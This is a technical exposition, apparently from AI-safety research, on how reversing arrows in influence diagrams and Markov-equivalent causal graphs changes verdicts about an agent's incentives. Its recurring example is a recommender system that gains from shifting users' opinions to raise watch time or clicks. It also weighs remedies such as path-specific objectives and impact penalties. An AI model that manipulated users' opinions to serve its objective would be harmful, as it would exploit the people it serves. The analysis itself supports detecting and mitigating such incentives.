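Decision analysts were reversing arrows in influence diagrams long before anyone used the diagrams to study AI systems' incentives. Arc reversal, known as arrow reversal in Howard and Matheson's *Influence Diagrams* (2005), applies Bayes' rule to an arrow between two uncertain variables. For example, it turns P(weather) P(forecast | weather) into P(forecast) P(weather | forecast). The best attainable utility stays the same because the joint distribution and the decision's inputs do not change.

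Shachter's 1986 paper *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* presented an algorithm that finds the optimal policy directly from a diagram, without first converting it to a decision tree. The algorithm relies on arc reversal, as Shachter explains in the later chapter. For the traveller, it works as follows:

1. The traveller doesn't observe the weather, so the algorithm has to average over it. It first reverses weather → forecast, which leaves satisfaction as the only child of weather.
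2. It averages over the weather. Satisfaction now depends only on the forecast and the activity, with expected scores of 8 and 2 for the beach and 6 for the museum.
3. It picks the best activity for each forecast, which gives 8 after a good forecast and 6 after a bad one.
4. It averages over the forecasts, which gives 7.

The diagram after step 1 would be wrong as a causal graph, since forecasts do not change the weather, but it gives the correct policy and value.

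Arc reversal can produce a graph that is not equivalent to the original, because the two variables also inherit each other's parents. In Shachter's HIV test example, risk behaviour affects infection, and both infection and the type of test affect the result. Reversing infection → result adds the arrows risk behaviour → result and type of test → infection. The new graph can still represent the original distribution, but it implies fewer independences.

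These extra arrows can change a graphical verdict. Suppose a doctor must decide on treatment before the result arrives, and the patient's health depends on the infection and the treatment. Knowing which type of test the laboratory used would not help the doctor choose. In the original graph, the type of test is d-separated from health because the result is an unobserved collider. After the reversal, type of test → infection → health is an open path, so the new graph admits value of information for the type of test, although the value calculated from the actual probabilities is still zero.

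Reversing a covered arrow avoids this problem. The two variables it connects already share all their other parents, so the reversal adds no other arrows. The arrow weather → forecast in the traveller example is covered, so both diagrams give the same graphical verdicts on value of information and the same numerical values.

Reversing arrows can still destroy a diagram's causal meaning. In *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, Heckerman and Shachter argue that ordinary influence diagrams don't represent causation adequately, and they propose a stricter form. However, calculating the value of information requires a causal interpretation only of the arrows at the decision.

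### Why the decision's inputs have to be known

Equivalent graphs can lead to contradictory advice if the decision has different inputs in each graph. Suppose a clinic's records list 100 patients' blood pressure, whether each patient received a drug, and a later health score. The records do not show whether the clinic measured blood pressure before or after prescribing the drug.

| Blood pressure | Drug | Patients | Health score |
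|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | 40 | 6 |
| High | No | 10 | 2 |
| Normal | Yes | 10 | 8 |
| Normal | No | 40 | 10 |

All three variables are adjacent to each other, and health has no children because it is the utility. The arrow between blood pressure and the drug is covered whichever way it points. The two possible graphs are therefore equivalent, and no amount of observational data could distinguish them.

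If the clinic measured blood pressure first, the arrow is pressure → drug. Doctors were mostly giving the drug to patients who needed it, and half of all patients have high blood pressure. The best policy is to treat only the patients with high blood pressure, which gives an average score of 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 8. A doctor without the reading should give everyone the drug, for an average of 7, so the reading is worth 1.

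If the clinic measured blood pressure after treatment, the arrow is drug → pressure, and the drug raises the share of patients with high blood pressure from 20 to 80 per cent. Treated patients average 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.4, and untreated patients average 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.4, so the best policy is never to prescribe the drug.

In this second graph, blood pressure is a descendant of the decision, so it cannot have value of information. Shachter makes the same point about a patient with suspected encephalitis, who cannot learn whether she will recover before choosing the treatment that affects her recovery. The decision affects utility through blood pressure, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on it.

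Reversing one arrow at the decision changes the best policy, the attainable utility and the kind of incentive that blood pressure can have. The clinic could find out which way the arrow points by checking when it took the readings.

### Several decisions

The graphical tests used so far apply to diagrams with one decision, but the argument about amounts also covers diagrams with several. The distribution under a new set of policies is the logged distribution multiplied by the ratio of new to old policy for each decision. If the analyst knows the inputs to every decision, all equivalent graphs still imply the same consequences for every set of policies, and so give the same value for each observation.

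If one of two Markov-equivalent graphs admits value of information, so does the other. Any model on one graph has a counterpart on the other with the same joint distribution, and every observation has the same value in both models.

That shared verdict is harder to work out from the graph, because a later decision can make an earlier one's information unnecessary. Van Merwijk and colleagues give an example in which an agent makes decision D and then decision D′. The agent can observe a random bit X at both, and scores 1 if D′ matches X. It could copy X at D and pass it on to D′. But it could equally ignore X at D and copy it at D′, so the agent gains nothing by observing X at D.

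The proof that information can be valuable at the earlier decision in a graph like this uses a more elaborate model. The agent's choice at D determines which bit of a hidden string it will see at D′. At D′, it must report the position and value of a bit, and it scores 1 if the value is correct. It can be sure of this only by reporting the bit it saw, which also reveals what it chose at D. It scores another 1 if that choice matched X. To be certain of scoring 2, the agent has to observe X at D.

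Van Merwijk and colleagues use constructions of this kind to prove that a test is complete for soluble diagrams. A diagram is soluble if its decisions can be ordered so that the agent can always choose the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules it followed at earlier ones. This holds, for example, whenever the agent remembers all its past decisions and observations. The test deletes non-requisite arrows into decisions one at a time until none are left, because each deletion can make another observation non-requisite. Nilsson and Lauritzen had already shown that the order of deletion does not affect the result and that the deleted arrows carry no valuable information. Van Merwijk and colleagues prove that, for every remaining arrow from a chance variable (one that is neither a decision nor a utility), the observation is valuable in some model.

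The test does not cover an agent's memory of its own past decisions. Suppose D affects utility both directly and through a later decision D′, which the agent makes after observing D. The arrow D → D′ remains after the deletions, but remembering D does not help the agent, because it can choose the best value of D in advance and plan D′ to suit it.

For diagrams that are not soluble, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) shows that an observation can be material in many of the graphs where the strongest existing test cannot rule this out, but there is still no complete test. Van Merwijk and colleagues leave it to future work to extend their methods to response incentives, value of control and instrumental control incentives.

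## Verdicts that change when an arrow is reversed

Response incentives, value of control and instrumental control incentives can differ between equivalent graphs even when the analyst knows every input to the decision. Such graphs predict the same consequences for every policy, but these three incentives also depend on what would happen if something other than the policy changed.

In an appendix, Everitt and colleagues compare two small diagrams that differ only in the direction of the arrow between two variables, X and Y. In the first, Y is a random bit, such as a fair coin toss, and the arrow runs from Y to X. In the second, X is the random bit and the arrow runs from X to Y. Both diagrams have the same joint distribution under every policy, but only the first admits a response incentive or value of control for Y.

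For example, suppose the bit that the arrow points to copies the other bit. The agent observes X and scores one point if its decision D matches X and another point if X is 1. In both diagrams, the best policy is to set D equal to X, which scores 1.5 points on average.

If Y → X, forcing Y to a different value changes X, and therefore D. An agent that could also choose Y would always set it to 1 and score 2. If X → Y, forcing Y to a different value affects neither X nor D, so controlling Y would not raise the agent's score.

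A new policy replaces only the decision's factor in the joint distribution, which is the same in both diagrams. An intervention on Y replaces Y's factor, which is different in each:

- If Y → X, then P(Y) P(X | Y) becomes P_new(Y) P(X | Y), which can change the distribution of X.
- If X → Y, then P(X) P(Y | X) becomes P(X) P_new(Y | X), which leaves the distribution of X as it was.

### A weaker kind of causality

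Some decision analysts would count both diagrams as causal. Heckerman and Shachter say that a decision causes a variable if the variable could turn out differently depending on what the person chooses, as lung cancer might depend on whether a smoker quits. One chance variable can also cause another, but only with respect to a decision that could change both. In their example, gender causes breast cancer with respect to a decision about genetic surgery at conception, but perhaps not with respect to one about an operation at birth.

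They wanted to define causation using simpler ideas than intervention. An intervention sets one variable and affects others only through it, and Pearl's framework takes this idea as basic. Suppose someone receives a large sum of money and knows it is stolen. To decide whether this is an intervention on their wealth alone, we must already know whether the theft would affect their happiness directly, rather than through their wealth.

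According to Everitt and colleagues, both diagrams of X and Y meet Heckerman and Shachter's standard because every variable that responds to the decision is a descendant of it. Under the same standard, an arrow between two effects of the decision can also point either way, since both effects remain descendants.

This is enough for choosing a policy. The decision maker needs to know what each choice would lead to, and none of the choices changes X or Y, so a mistake about the arrow between them would never lead to a worse choice. Response incentives and value of control concern changes to Y that the decision maker cannot make.

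We can make the standard stricter by adding a decision for each intervention of interest. Suppose a new decision S sets Y, and Y affects X. Then X responds to S and must be a descendant of S, so a diagram with S → Y ← X fails the standard. Everitt and colleagues note that giving every node a new decision as a parent makes the diagram fully causal.

Heckerman and Shachter's approach is also a reminder to specify the intervention. "Changing a user's age" could mean editing the birth year on their account or imagining that they were born in another decade. A recommender might respond to only one of these changes. An analyst who cares about both should give them separate nodes.

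### The recommender's four graphs

In the recommender example, knowing that the profile H was the decision's only input reduced 36 graphs to four. All four contain H → D, H → O, H → W, D → O, D → W and W → U, where D is the choice of posts, O the user's later opinion, W the watch time and U the utility. They differ in the direction of the edge between H and the background attribute A, and of the edge between O and W.

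H is a requisite observation in every graph, because H → W → U is an open path. The minimal reduction therefore removes nothing, and we can apply the four tests directly. The table lists the variables other than D and U that pass each test.

| Incentive | A → H, O → W | A → H, W → O | H → A, O → W | H → A, W → O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | H | H | H | H |
| Response incentive | A, H | A, H | H | H |
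| Value of control | A, H, O, W | A, H, W | H, O, W | H, W |
| Instrumental control incentive | O, W | W | O, W | W |

Applying four tests to each of four variables gives 16 verdicts, of which 12 stay the same across the Markov-equivalent graphs and four change. A has a response incentive and value of control only if the graph contains A → H, because A has no children when that arrow is reversed. Likewise, O has value of control and an instrumental control incentive only if the graph contains O → W.

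A has no value of information whichever way the edge between A and H points, because H blocks the only path from A to the utility. So if the edge is A → H, the graph admits a response incentive on A even though the agent would gain nothing by observing it, as with race in the grade example.

The verdicts on H follow from a general rule that if an observation is requisite, every graph in the restricted class admits a response incentive and value of control for it. A requisite observation's arrow into the decision D survives in the minimal reduction, and at least one utility is downstream of D, so the observation has a directed path to D and on to a utility.

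A non-requisite observation has no such guarantee. In the calorie example, we can reverse both arrows in activity → step count → distance estimate without changing the independences or the decision's inputs. The recommender can ignore the distance estimate in either graph. But in the reversed graph, changing the estimate would change the step count and therefore the recommendation, so the graph admits a response incentive on the estimate. We know the reversed graph is wrong because the software calculates the estimate from the step count.

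The verdict on an instrumental control incentive can change only for a variable X that is a descendant of the decision D. D has the same descendants in every graph in the restricted class, so the verdict changes only if some of those graphs have a path from X to a utility and others don't, as is the case for O.

Carey and colleagues cite Miller and colleagues for the claim that incentives cannot be inferred without causal assumptions. The 12 fixed queries are consistent with this claim because they depend on the list of inputs and the absence of hidden common causes, which are both causal assumptions.

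### Responding to a background attribute

A numerical example shows how much the direction of A — H can matter. Let A and H be fair bits that agree with probability 0.9. Users watch for an hour if D = H = 1, for 0.6 hours if D = H = 0, and not at all if D and H differ. Opinion has no effect on watch time here, and utility is the number of hours watched.

The only optimal policy is to copy H, which gives an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 hours.

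| Quantity | A → H | H → A |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that D = 1 among users with A = 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability that D = 1 if someone sets A to 1 for every user | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Best average utility | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Best average utility if the agent also chooses A | 0.96 | 0.8 |

Anyone could calculate the first row from a log of the optimal policy's decisions. The second row depends on the arrow's direction. If A → H, setting A to 1 gives 90 per cent of users a profile of 1, and the policy copies the profile. If H → A, the intervention doesn't change anyone's profile, so half of users still have H = 1.

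The last row shows the best score when the agent can choose A as well as D. If A → H, the agent would set A to 1 for everyone and score 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. If H → A, it would gain nothing by setting A.

The difference matters for fairness. Carey contrasts early definitions of fairness, which use only the statistics of decisions, with later ones that depend on what causes a decision. Demographic parity, one of the early definitions, requires each group to receive a given decision at the same rate. In both graphs, 90 per cent of users with A = 1 receive D = 1, compared with 10 per cent of users with A = 0, so the policy violates demographic parity by the same amount.

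But the policy is counterfactually unfair only if A → H, because only then would changing A change the decision. An auditor with unlimited observational data could therefore measure the gap between the groups exactly and still not know whether the optimal policy is counterfactually fair.

The direction of the arrow between A and H is obvious if A is age, but not if A is a user's political affiliation and H is a summary of what they have read. People choose reading that suits their politics, and reading can also change their politics. If both happen over time, the analyst needs separate nodes for earlier and later affiliation, since the graph cannot contain a cycle.

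### Controlling an opinion

For the edge between opinion and watch time, a smaller model is enough. Leave out the profile, so D has no parents, and let D, O and W each be 0 or 1. Choosing D = 1 raises the probability that O = 1 from 0.2 to 0.8. The probability that the user keeps watching is

P(W = 1 | D, O) = 0.1 + 0.2D + 0.6O,

and U = W. If the agent chooses D = 1, its expected utility is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.78. If it chooses D = 0, its expected utility is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.22. The best choice is therefore D = 1.

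These numbers are equally consistent with the opinion affecting watching and with watching affecting the opinion. Suppose D = 1 leads 78 per cent of users to keep watching, and the opinion forms afterwards. If O = 1 for about 92 per cent of those who kept watching and 36 per cent of those who did not, the joint distribution given D = 1 is exactly the same. Bayes' rule gives figures that do the same for D = 0.

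To test for an instrumental control incentive, we keep D = 1 but give O the value it would have had under D = 0.

| Situation | Expected utility if O → W | Expected utility if W → O |
|---|---|---|
| D = 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| D = 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| D = 1, with O as it would be under D = 0 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| D = 1, with the agent setting O to 1 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

If O → W, the utility in the third row falls from 0.78 to 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42, so the model has an instrumental control incentive on O. The agent gains 0.56 by choosing D = 1 over D = 0, but loses 0.36 of that gain if the opinion does not change. If W → O, changing the opinion has no effect on watching, so the utility stays at 0.78. The fourth row shows the corresponding flip in value of control.

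Among users shown D = 1, those with O = 1 keep watching 90 per cent of the time and those with O = 0 do so 30 per cent of the time. The same figures would appear if watching changed opinions and opinions had no effect on watching, so they don't prove that the recommender gains from changing opinions.

Carey also proves that the graphical test for whether an agent can intend to influence a variable is the same as the test for an instrumental control incentive. Reversing an arrow therefore changes both verdicts for the same variables. In a particular model, intent can be harder to establish. Under one definition, which Carey takes from earlier work, an agent intends to influence a variable if a worse policy would do as well as the optimal one were it guaranteed the same effect on that variable.

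In the model with O → W, if D = 0 produced the same opinions as D = 1, the expected utility of D = 0 would be 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58, still below the 0.78 for D = 1. Opinion alone does not explain why the agent prefers D = 1, so this model has an instrumental control incentive on opinion without this kind of intent.

### The effect on opinion does not flip

The optimal recommender raises the share of users with O = 1 from 20 to 80 per cent whichever way the arrow points. The direction of the arrow determines whether the recommender benefits from this change.

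Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. If W → O, watch time is such a proxy, because the recommender has an incentive to increase watch time and doing so also changes opinions.

Carey's thesis introduces the impact incentive to cover side effects as well as effects that serve the agent's goal. The analyst chooses a baseline policy, a way to measure distance and a threshold. An impact incentive is present on X if, in some situation, every optimal policy moves X further than the threshold from its value under the baseline. (The printed definition covers only variables that are not descendants of the decision. This appears to be a slip, because the theorem about it requires a descendant.)

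A graph admits an impact incentive on X exactly when X and at least one utility are descendants of D. Any variable that meets the condition for an instrumental control incentive also meets this one, because it lies on a path from D to a utility.

Impact verdicts are fixed once the inputs to the decision D are known, because D then has the same descendants in every equivalent graph. In all four recommender graphs, O and W admit an impact incentive and A and H do not. If the inputs are unknown, the verdict can change. In the clinic example, blood pressure is a descendant of the drug decision in one graph and an input to it in the other.

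The size of the impact is fixed too if we measure it by comparing distributions. Carey suggests the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Between opinions under D = 1 and opinions under D = 0, it is

0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.8) = 1.2 bits.

Carey points out that experiments can measure the two distributions. The log alone is enough to determine them under the same conditions under which it is enough to calculate the value of information.

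Comparing each user's opinion under the two policies is harder. At least 60 per cent of users would have different opinions under D = 0 and D = 1, and the figure could be as high as 100 per cent if the 80 per cent with O = 0 under D = 0 would all switch to 1 under D = 1 and the other 20 per cent would switch to 0. Knowing the direction of the arrow between O and W would not determine the exact figure, because nobody observes the same user under both policies.

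### Choosing a remedy without knowing the arrow

These differences affect what a developer can do about unwanted influence. One remedy Carey discusses is a path-specific objective, which rewards the agent as if its decision could not affect a chosen variable. To calculate that reward for D = 1, the developer must know which way the arrow between O and W points. When opinion is held at the value it would have if D = 0, the correct reward is 0.42 if O → W and 0.78 if W → O.

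With the correct reward, the agent in this example would still choose D = 1, since D = 0 scores only 0.22. The objective removes the incentive to influence opinion, but the share of users with O = 1 still rises to 80 per cent. Carey notes that path-specific objectives allow this kind of drift, and recommends them when the concern is deliberate manipulation.

The alternative is an impact measure, which penalises the agent for moving the variable away from a baseline. Suppose the penalty is λ times the amount by which the share of users with O = 1 exceeds 20 per cent. D = 1 then scores 0.78 − 0.6λ and D = 0 scores 0.22, so the agent switches to D = 0 when λ is above about 0.93. This threshold is the same in both graphs, so the developer can calculate it without knowing which way the arrow points.

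The penalty also makes one of the verdicts that differed between graphs the same in all of them. The penalty is a new utility that depends on O, so every graph now contains the path D → O → penalty and admits an instrumental control incentive on opinion. Carey notes that the penalty gives the agent a reason to control the variable, in order to keep it close to the baseline.

An instrumental control incentive can also appear or disappear when the arrows stay the same and only the description of the agent changes. Carey gives the example of a Q-learner, which learns to estimate the expected reward of each decision and picks the one with the highest estimate. If we treat the actual reward as the utility, the next state of the environment lies between the decision and the utility, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on it. If we treat the estimate as the utility, the next state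 becomes a side effect, and the graph doesn't admit that incentive. Under both descriptions, the system behaves identically and the graph admits an impact incentive on the next state.

### A control incentive that never flips

In the content-recommendation example, by contrast, the instrumental control incentive on the user's influenced opinions is the same in every Markov-equivalent graph. Original opinions and posts both point to influenced opinions, which point to clicks. The other arrows form the chain original opinions → model of opinions → posts → clicks.

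The following steps find the equivalent graphs:

1. Original opinions and posts are not adjacent, so their arrows into influenced opinions form a v-structure, and both directions are fixed.
2. Original opinions are not adjacent to clicks either, so Meek's first rule gives influenced opinions → clicks.
3. The second rule gives posts → clicks, because the opposite arrow would close a cycle.
4. The remaining edges form the line original opinions — model of opinions — posts. It cannot contain a collider, so its arrows point away from one of the three nodes.

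The class therefore has three members, all containing the path posts → influenced opinions → clicks. So every graph in the class admits an instrumental control incentive on influenced opinions, even if the analyst does not know what the recommender takes as input.

If we know that the model of opinions is the recommender's input, two graphs remain, which differ only in the direction of the arrow between original opinions and the model. If the arrow points from original opinions to the model, there is a response incentive on original opinions, because a directed path runs from them through the model to the decision about which posts to show. If the arrow is reversed, there is no response incentive, because the only child of original opinions is influenced opinions, and no directed path leads from influenced opinions to the decision. Time order rules out the reversed arrow if the user held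 the original opinions before anyone built the model.

Value of control on original opinions does not change, because both graphs contain the path original opinions → influenced opinions → clicks. A single reversal can therefore change one incentive on a variable but not another.

The control incentive is fixed here because original opinions affect clicks only through influenced opinions and the recommender's choices. In the watch-time example, the profile is also adjacent to watch time, so step 2 has no counterpart.

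Suppose we add an arrow from original opinions to clicks, perhaps because users click out of habit on posts they no longer agree with. Influenced opinions and clicks would then share all their other parents, so the arrow between them would be covered. If clicks were the utility, that arrow still couldn't be reversed, because utility nodes have no children by convention. But if we split the metric into clicks and a separate reward, as with watch time, the arrow could point either way, and there would be an instrumental control incentive on influenced opinions only if it pointed from opinions to clicks.

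A team can check for this extra arrow in its data. In the original diagram, original opinions and clicks are independent given the posts and the influenced opinions. If this independence does not hold in the data, the argument in step 2 fails, and the team needs other evidence about whether opinions affect clicks or the reverse.

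## Testing a verdict for the whole class without listing its graphs

The earlier examples used classes small enough to list by hand, but a class can contain millions of graphs. Listing them is unnecessary because each incentive question whose answer can vary within a class reduces to whether one variable is an ancestor of another. Published tests can classify that relation for the whole class at once as "always", "never" or "depends".

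### How large the classes are

The largest class on n variables contains the n! graphs in which every pair of variables is adjacent. For ten variables, that is 3,628,800 graphs.

Most classes are far smaller. In *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models* (2013), Gillispie and Perlman used a computer program to count all classes on up to ten variables. The ratio of classes to graphs approached 0.267, or just under four graphs per class on average, and the most common class size was one. Schmid and Sly proved in *On the number and size of Markov equivalence classes* (2022) that the expected size of a randomly chosen graph's class is below a fixed constant, however many variables there are.

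These averages give every graph the same weight, and almost all large graphs are dense. In *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes*, Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025) show that sparse graphs, which they consider more realistic, have much larger classes. If the average number of neighbours per variable stays fixed, the expected class size grows almost exponentially with the number of variables. They prove this by finding covered arrows that share no endpoints. Reversing one of these leaves the others covered, so k of them give at least 2^k equivalent graphs, which is over a million when k is 20.

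*Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Counting and Sampling Markov Equivalent DAGs* (Wienöbst, Bannach and Liśkiewicz, 2020) presents the first polynomial-time algorithm for counting the graphs in a class without listing them. On one family of random graphs with up to 4,096 variables, the algorithm always finished in under a minute, while the competing programs failed above 1,024 variables.

Background knowledge makes counting harder. Wienöbst and colleagues prove that counting the members of an arbitrary MPDAG is #P-complete, and #P-complete problems are widely believed to have no efficient algorithm.

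The restricted class avoids this difficulty if the analyst knows every input to the decision D. Knowing these inputs fixes the direction of the same edges as an experiment on D would. The convention that utilities have no children likewise fixes the edges that an experiment on each utility would. The restricted class is therefore the class that would remain after experiments on D and each utility. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Counting and Sampling Markov Equivalent DAGs with Applications* (2022) extends efficient counting to such classes.

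The same algorithms can draw random members of a class on which to check a verdict. If two sampled graphs give different verdicts, the verdict depends on the graph, but agreement across the sample does not prove that the whole class agrees. Suppose 100 variables form an undirected line, and the last one points to D. The class has 100 members, one for each possible starting node, and the first variable is an ancestor of D in only one of them. A random sample of 50 graphs, drawn with replacement, would miss that graph about 60 per cent of the time.

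The share of graphs in a Markov equivalence class that admit an incentive is not the probability that the true graph admits it, because the data give no reason to treat these graphs as equally likely.

### From incentives to ancestors

Suppose the analyst knows every input to D. Value of information is then the same throughout the restricted class, so we can read it from any one member. The other three incentives become questions about ancestors:

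- **Response incentive on X:** is X an ancestor of D in the minimal reduction?
- **Value of control on X:** is X an ancestor of a utility in the minimal reduction?
- **Instrumental control incentive on X:** is X a descendant of D and an ancestor of a utility? The first part has the same answer in every graph.

If there are several utilities, X may be an ancestor of one utility in some graphs and of another in the rest. Testing each utility separately would give "depends" for both, although X is an ancestor of some utility in every graph. We can avoid this by adding a node T for total utility, with an arrow from each utility to T, and testing whether X is an ancestor of T.

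The first two questions concern the minimal reduction, which we can also construct for the whole class at once. The same observations are non-requisite in every member, so we delete their arrows into D from the MPDAG. The result represents exactly the minimal reductions of the restricted class. To check this, direct its remaining edges in any way that creates no cycle or new v-structure, then put the deleted arrows back:

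1. Restoring an arrow R → D could create a cycle only if D had a path to R. But D has the same descendants in every member, so any edge between a descendant and a non-descendant is already directed towards the descendant. No path from D can reach R.
2. D's parents are the same as before, so no v-structure at D has changed.
3. If D → C and R is adjacent to C, then R → C was already directed, since the opposite arrow would create a cycle. Restoring R → D therefore removes only the v-structures that deleting it created.

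The graph with its arrows restored therefore belongs to the restricted class.

### Possible and definite ancestors

Perković and colleagues prove that X is an ancestor of Y in at least one member of an MPDAG exactly when the MPDAG contains a possibly causal path from X to Y. A path is possibly causal if no later node on it has an arrow to an earlier one.

Checking every pair of nodes on every path would be slow. Perković and colleagues show that searching only unshielded paths, in which no node is adjacent to the node two steps later, is enough. On these paths, only the edges along the path need checking. If the first edge points away from X, Meek's first rule directs all the others the same way. The search also excludes the misleading path q — r — s from the earlier four-node example, because q and s are adjacent.

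*A Local Method for Identifying Causal Relations under Markov Equivalence* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) defines the critical set, which we need to find out whether X is an ancestor of Y in every member of the class. The critical set of X with respect to Y contains every neighbour of X that lies on a chordless, possibly causal path from X to Y. A path is chordless if no edge joins two nodes that are not consecutive on it.

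In any given member, X is an ancestor of Y exactly when X has an arrow into the critical set:

- If X → B for some B in the critical set, the first rule directs the rest of B's chordless path towards Y.
- If X is an ancestor of Y, take the shortest directed path between them. It has no chords, since a chord would either create a cycle or provide a shorter path. Its second node is therefore in the critical set.

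So X is a definite ancestor unless, in some member of the class, every edge between X and the critical set points towards X. This cannot happen if one of those edges already points away from X, or if two nodes in the critical set are not adjacent, because their arrows into X would form a new v-structure. Fang and colleagues prove that in a CPDAG these are the only two obstacles. Roumpelaki and colleagues had claimed this result in 2016, but part of their proof was flawed. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) extends the criterion to MPDAGs.

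### The procedure

The following steps combine these results with the incentive criteria of Everitt and colleagues:

1. Build the MPDAG from the CPDAG, the list of D's inputs and the rule that utilities have no children. Direct its remaining edges in any permitted way to obtain one member.
2. Use d-separation in that member to find the non-requisite observations and to answer any question about value of information.
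3. Delete the arrows from the non-requisite observations into D from the MPDAG, and add the total utility T.
4. For a response incentive on X, choose D as the target. For value of control or an instrumental control incentive, choose T. For an instrumental control incentive, return "never" if X is not a descendant of D.
5. Find the critical set of X with respect to the target.
6. Return "never" if the critical set is empty. Return "always" if X has an arrow into it or if two of its members are not adjacent. Otherwise, return "depends".

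In the recommender example, the user's opinion O is a descendant of D, and the only chordless, possibly causal path from O to T is O — W → U → T, so the critical set is {W}. The edge O — W is undirected, and a single node cannot form a non-adjacent pair, so the verdict is "depends", as we found by listing the four graphs.

Zuo and colleagues' search for the critical set takes time at most proportional to the number of edges in the graph times the number of X's children and undirected neighbours. The search is therefore efficient even for MPDAGs whose members are hard to count.

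If some of D's inputs are unknown, the analyst can run the procedure for each set of inputs compatible with the MPDAG. The overall answer is "always" or "never" only if every run gives that answer.

Fang and colleagues also give a version that works directly on data, without learning the whole CPDAG. It needs the parents of X in the CPDAG, its undirected neighbours, and the edges among those neighbours. To find out whether X causes Y:

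1. If X and Y are independent given X's parents, X is never a cause of Y.
2. If they are dependent given the parents and all the undirected neighbours, X is always a cause, and some directed path is common to every member.
3. Otherwise, find the maximal cliques among the undirected neighbours. These are the groups in which all pairs are adjacent and to which no other neighbour can be added. X is always a cause if X and Y are dependent given the parents and each clique in turn. If they are independent for at least one clique, the answer is "depends".

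For m cliques, this takes at most m + 2 independence tests. *Local Causal Discovery with Background Knowledge* (2024) gives similar tests for MPDAGs. These tests are most convenient for instrumental control incentives, which do not require the minimal reduction.

### Always an ancestor, but by different paths

Consider a graph with the edges X — B, X — C, B → U and C → U, where B and C are not adjacent. No edge at X is directed, so it may seem that X's influence on U must depend on the graph. The class has three members:

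- B ← X → C, where X affects U through both B and C
- B → X → C, where X affects U through C
- C → X → B, where X affects U through B

X is an ancestor of U in all three graphs, although no directed path from X to U appears in all of them. The fourth way to direct the edges at X is excluded because it would create the v-structure B → X ← C. The critical set {B, C} contains a non-adjacent pair, so the procedure correctly returns "always".

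In a medical example from Fang and colleagues, smoking is joined by undirected edges to lung cancer and bronchitis, which both lead to shortness of breath. In every equivalent graph, smoking is a cause of shortness of breath, though in some of them lung cancer or bronchitis causes smoking.

This pattern can also produce an instrumental control incentive. Suppose a recommender with no observations chooses posts D, which affect a user's mood X, session length B and number of comments C. Advertising revenue U depends on B and C. The edges X — B and X — C can be directed in three ways, and all three resulting graphs admit an instrumental control incentive on mood, which an analyst would miss by looking only for directed paths in the drawing.

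### Two incentives that exclude each other

The ban on new v-structures can also prevent two incentives from occurring together. Suppose a recommender's only input is a requisite profile X. Undirected edges join X to the user's political affiliation B and union membership C, which are not adjacent to each other.

| Graph | Response incentive on B | Response incentive on C |
|---|---|---|
| B → X → C | admitted | not admitted |
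| C → X → B | not admitted | admitted |
| B ← X → C | not admitted | not admitted |

The procedure returns "depends" for both B and C, but no graph in the class admits a response incentive on both attributes. The two answers therefore cannot be treated as independent.

To test the two together, we can assume one of them. B can be an ancestor of D only if B → X, so we direct that edge and apply Meek's rules, which give X → C. When we run the procedure again, it returns "never" for C. If B could reach D through several neighbours, we would test each possible first arrow separately.

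### The possible sizes of an effect

An answer of "always" doesn't give the size of an effect, which may differ between members of the class. The IDA method (Maathuis and colleagues, 2009) estimates the set of possible sizes. Perković and colleagues explain that it relies on the fact that adjusting for a variable's parents is enough to remove confounding. If we know X's parents and Y is not one of them, we can calculate the effect of X on Y from observational data. If Y is a parent of X, the effect is zero. IDA therefore finds each possible set of parents for X and calculates one effect per set, without listing whole graphs.

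In the mood example, the possible sets of parents for X are {D}, {D, B} and {D, C}. Suppose the relationships are linear and U = 2B + C. Among users who see the same posts, an increase of one standard deviation in mood is associated with an increase of half a standard deviation in both B and C.

| Graph | Parents of mood X | Effect on U of raising X by one unit |
|---|---|---|
| B ← X → C | D | 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
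| B → X → C | D, B | 0.5 |
| C → X → B | D, C | 2 × 0.5 = 1 |

We can tell from the data that the effect is at least 0.5, but not which value is correct. By contrast, in the earlier model of opinion O and watching W, IDA gives 0.6 for the effect of O on W if O → W, and 0 if W → O.

Background knowledge can make the original, local version of IDA return impossible sets of parents. In the four-node example with s → q, it lists {q} as a possible parent set of r. This would require q → r and r → s, which form a cycle with s → q. Perković and colleagues fix this by testing each proposed set with Meek's rules.

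They also give conditions for finding a single answer by adjusting for other variables. One is that every possibly causal path from X to Y begins with a directed edge. In 2020, Perković proved that this condition alone determines whether any method can identify the effect. The mood example fails it because both paths from X to U begin with an undirected edge.

In simulations on 20,000 random CPDAGs without background knowledge, adjustment could identify about 90 per cent of all effects but only about 70 per cent of the nonzero ones. The overall rate is higher partly because a zero effect is often easy to establish from the absence of a possibly causal path.

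The same idea gives the possible values of control. Letting the agent choose how X is set turns X into a second decision whose inputs are X's parents. By the earlier result for several decisions, the only part of the graph that then affects the best attainable utility is which variables are inputs to D and X. The value of control therefore takes at most one value for each possible set of X's parents. For the background attribute A in the recommender example, it is 0.96 − 0.8 = 0.16 if A → H and 0 if H → A. As before, the log must include every variable and every choice in every context.

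### When the graph is not enough

The strength of an instrumental control incentive can remain unknown even when every arrow is known. The incentive's definition uses the value X would have had under a different decision (a nested counterfactual), so measuring it can require knowing how the same person would have reacted to both decisions.

Suppose the graph is D → V → X → U plus an arrow V → U, where V is a user's mood and X is an opinion that copies it. Utility is 1 if V and X are both 1, and 0 otherwise. V equals 1 for 40 per cent of users if D = 0 and for 60 per cent if D = 1. The best decision is D = 1, with an expected utility of 0.6.

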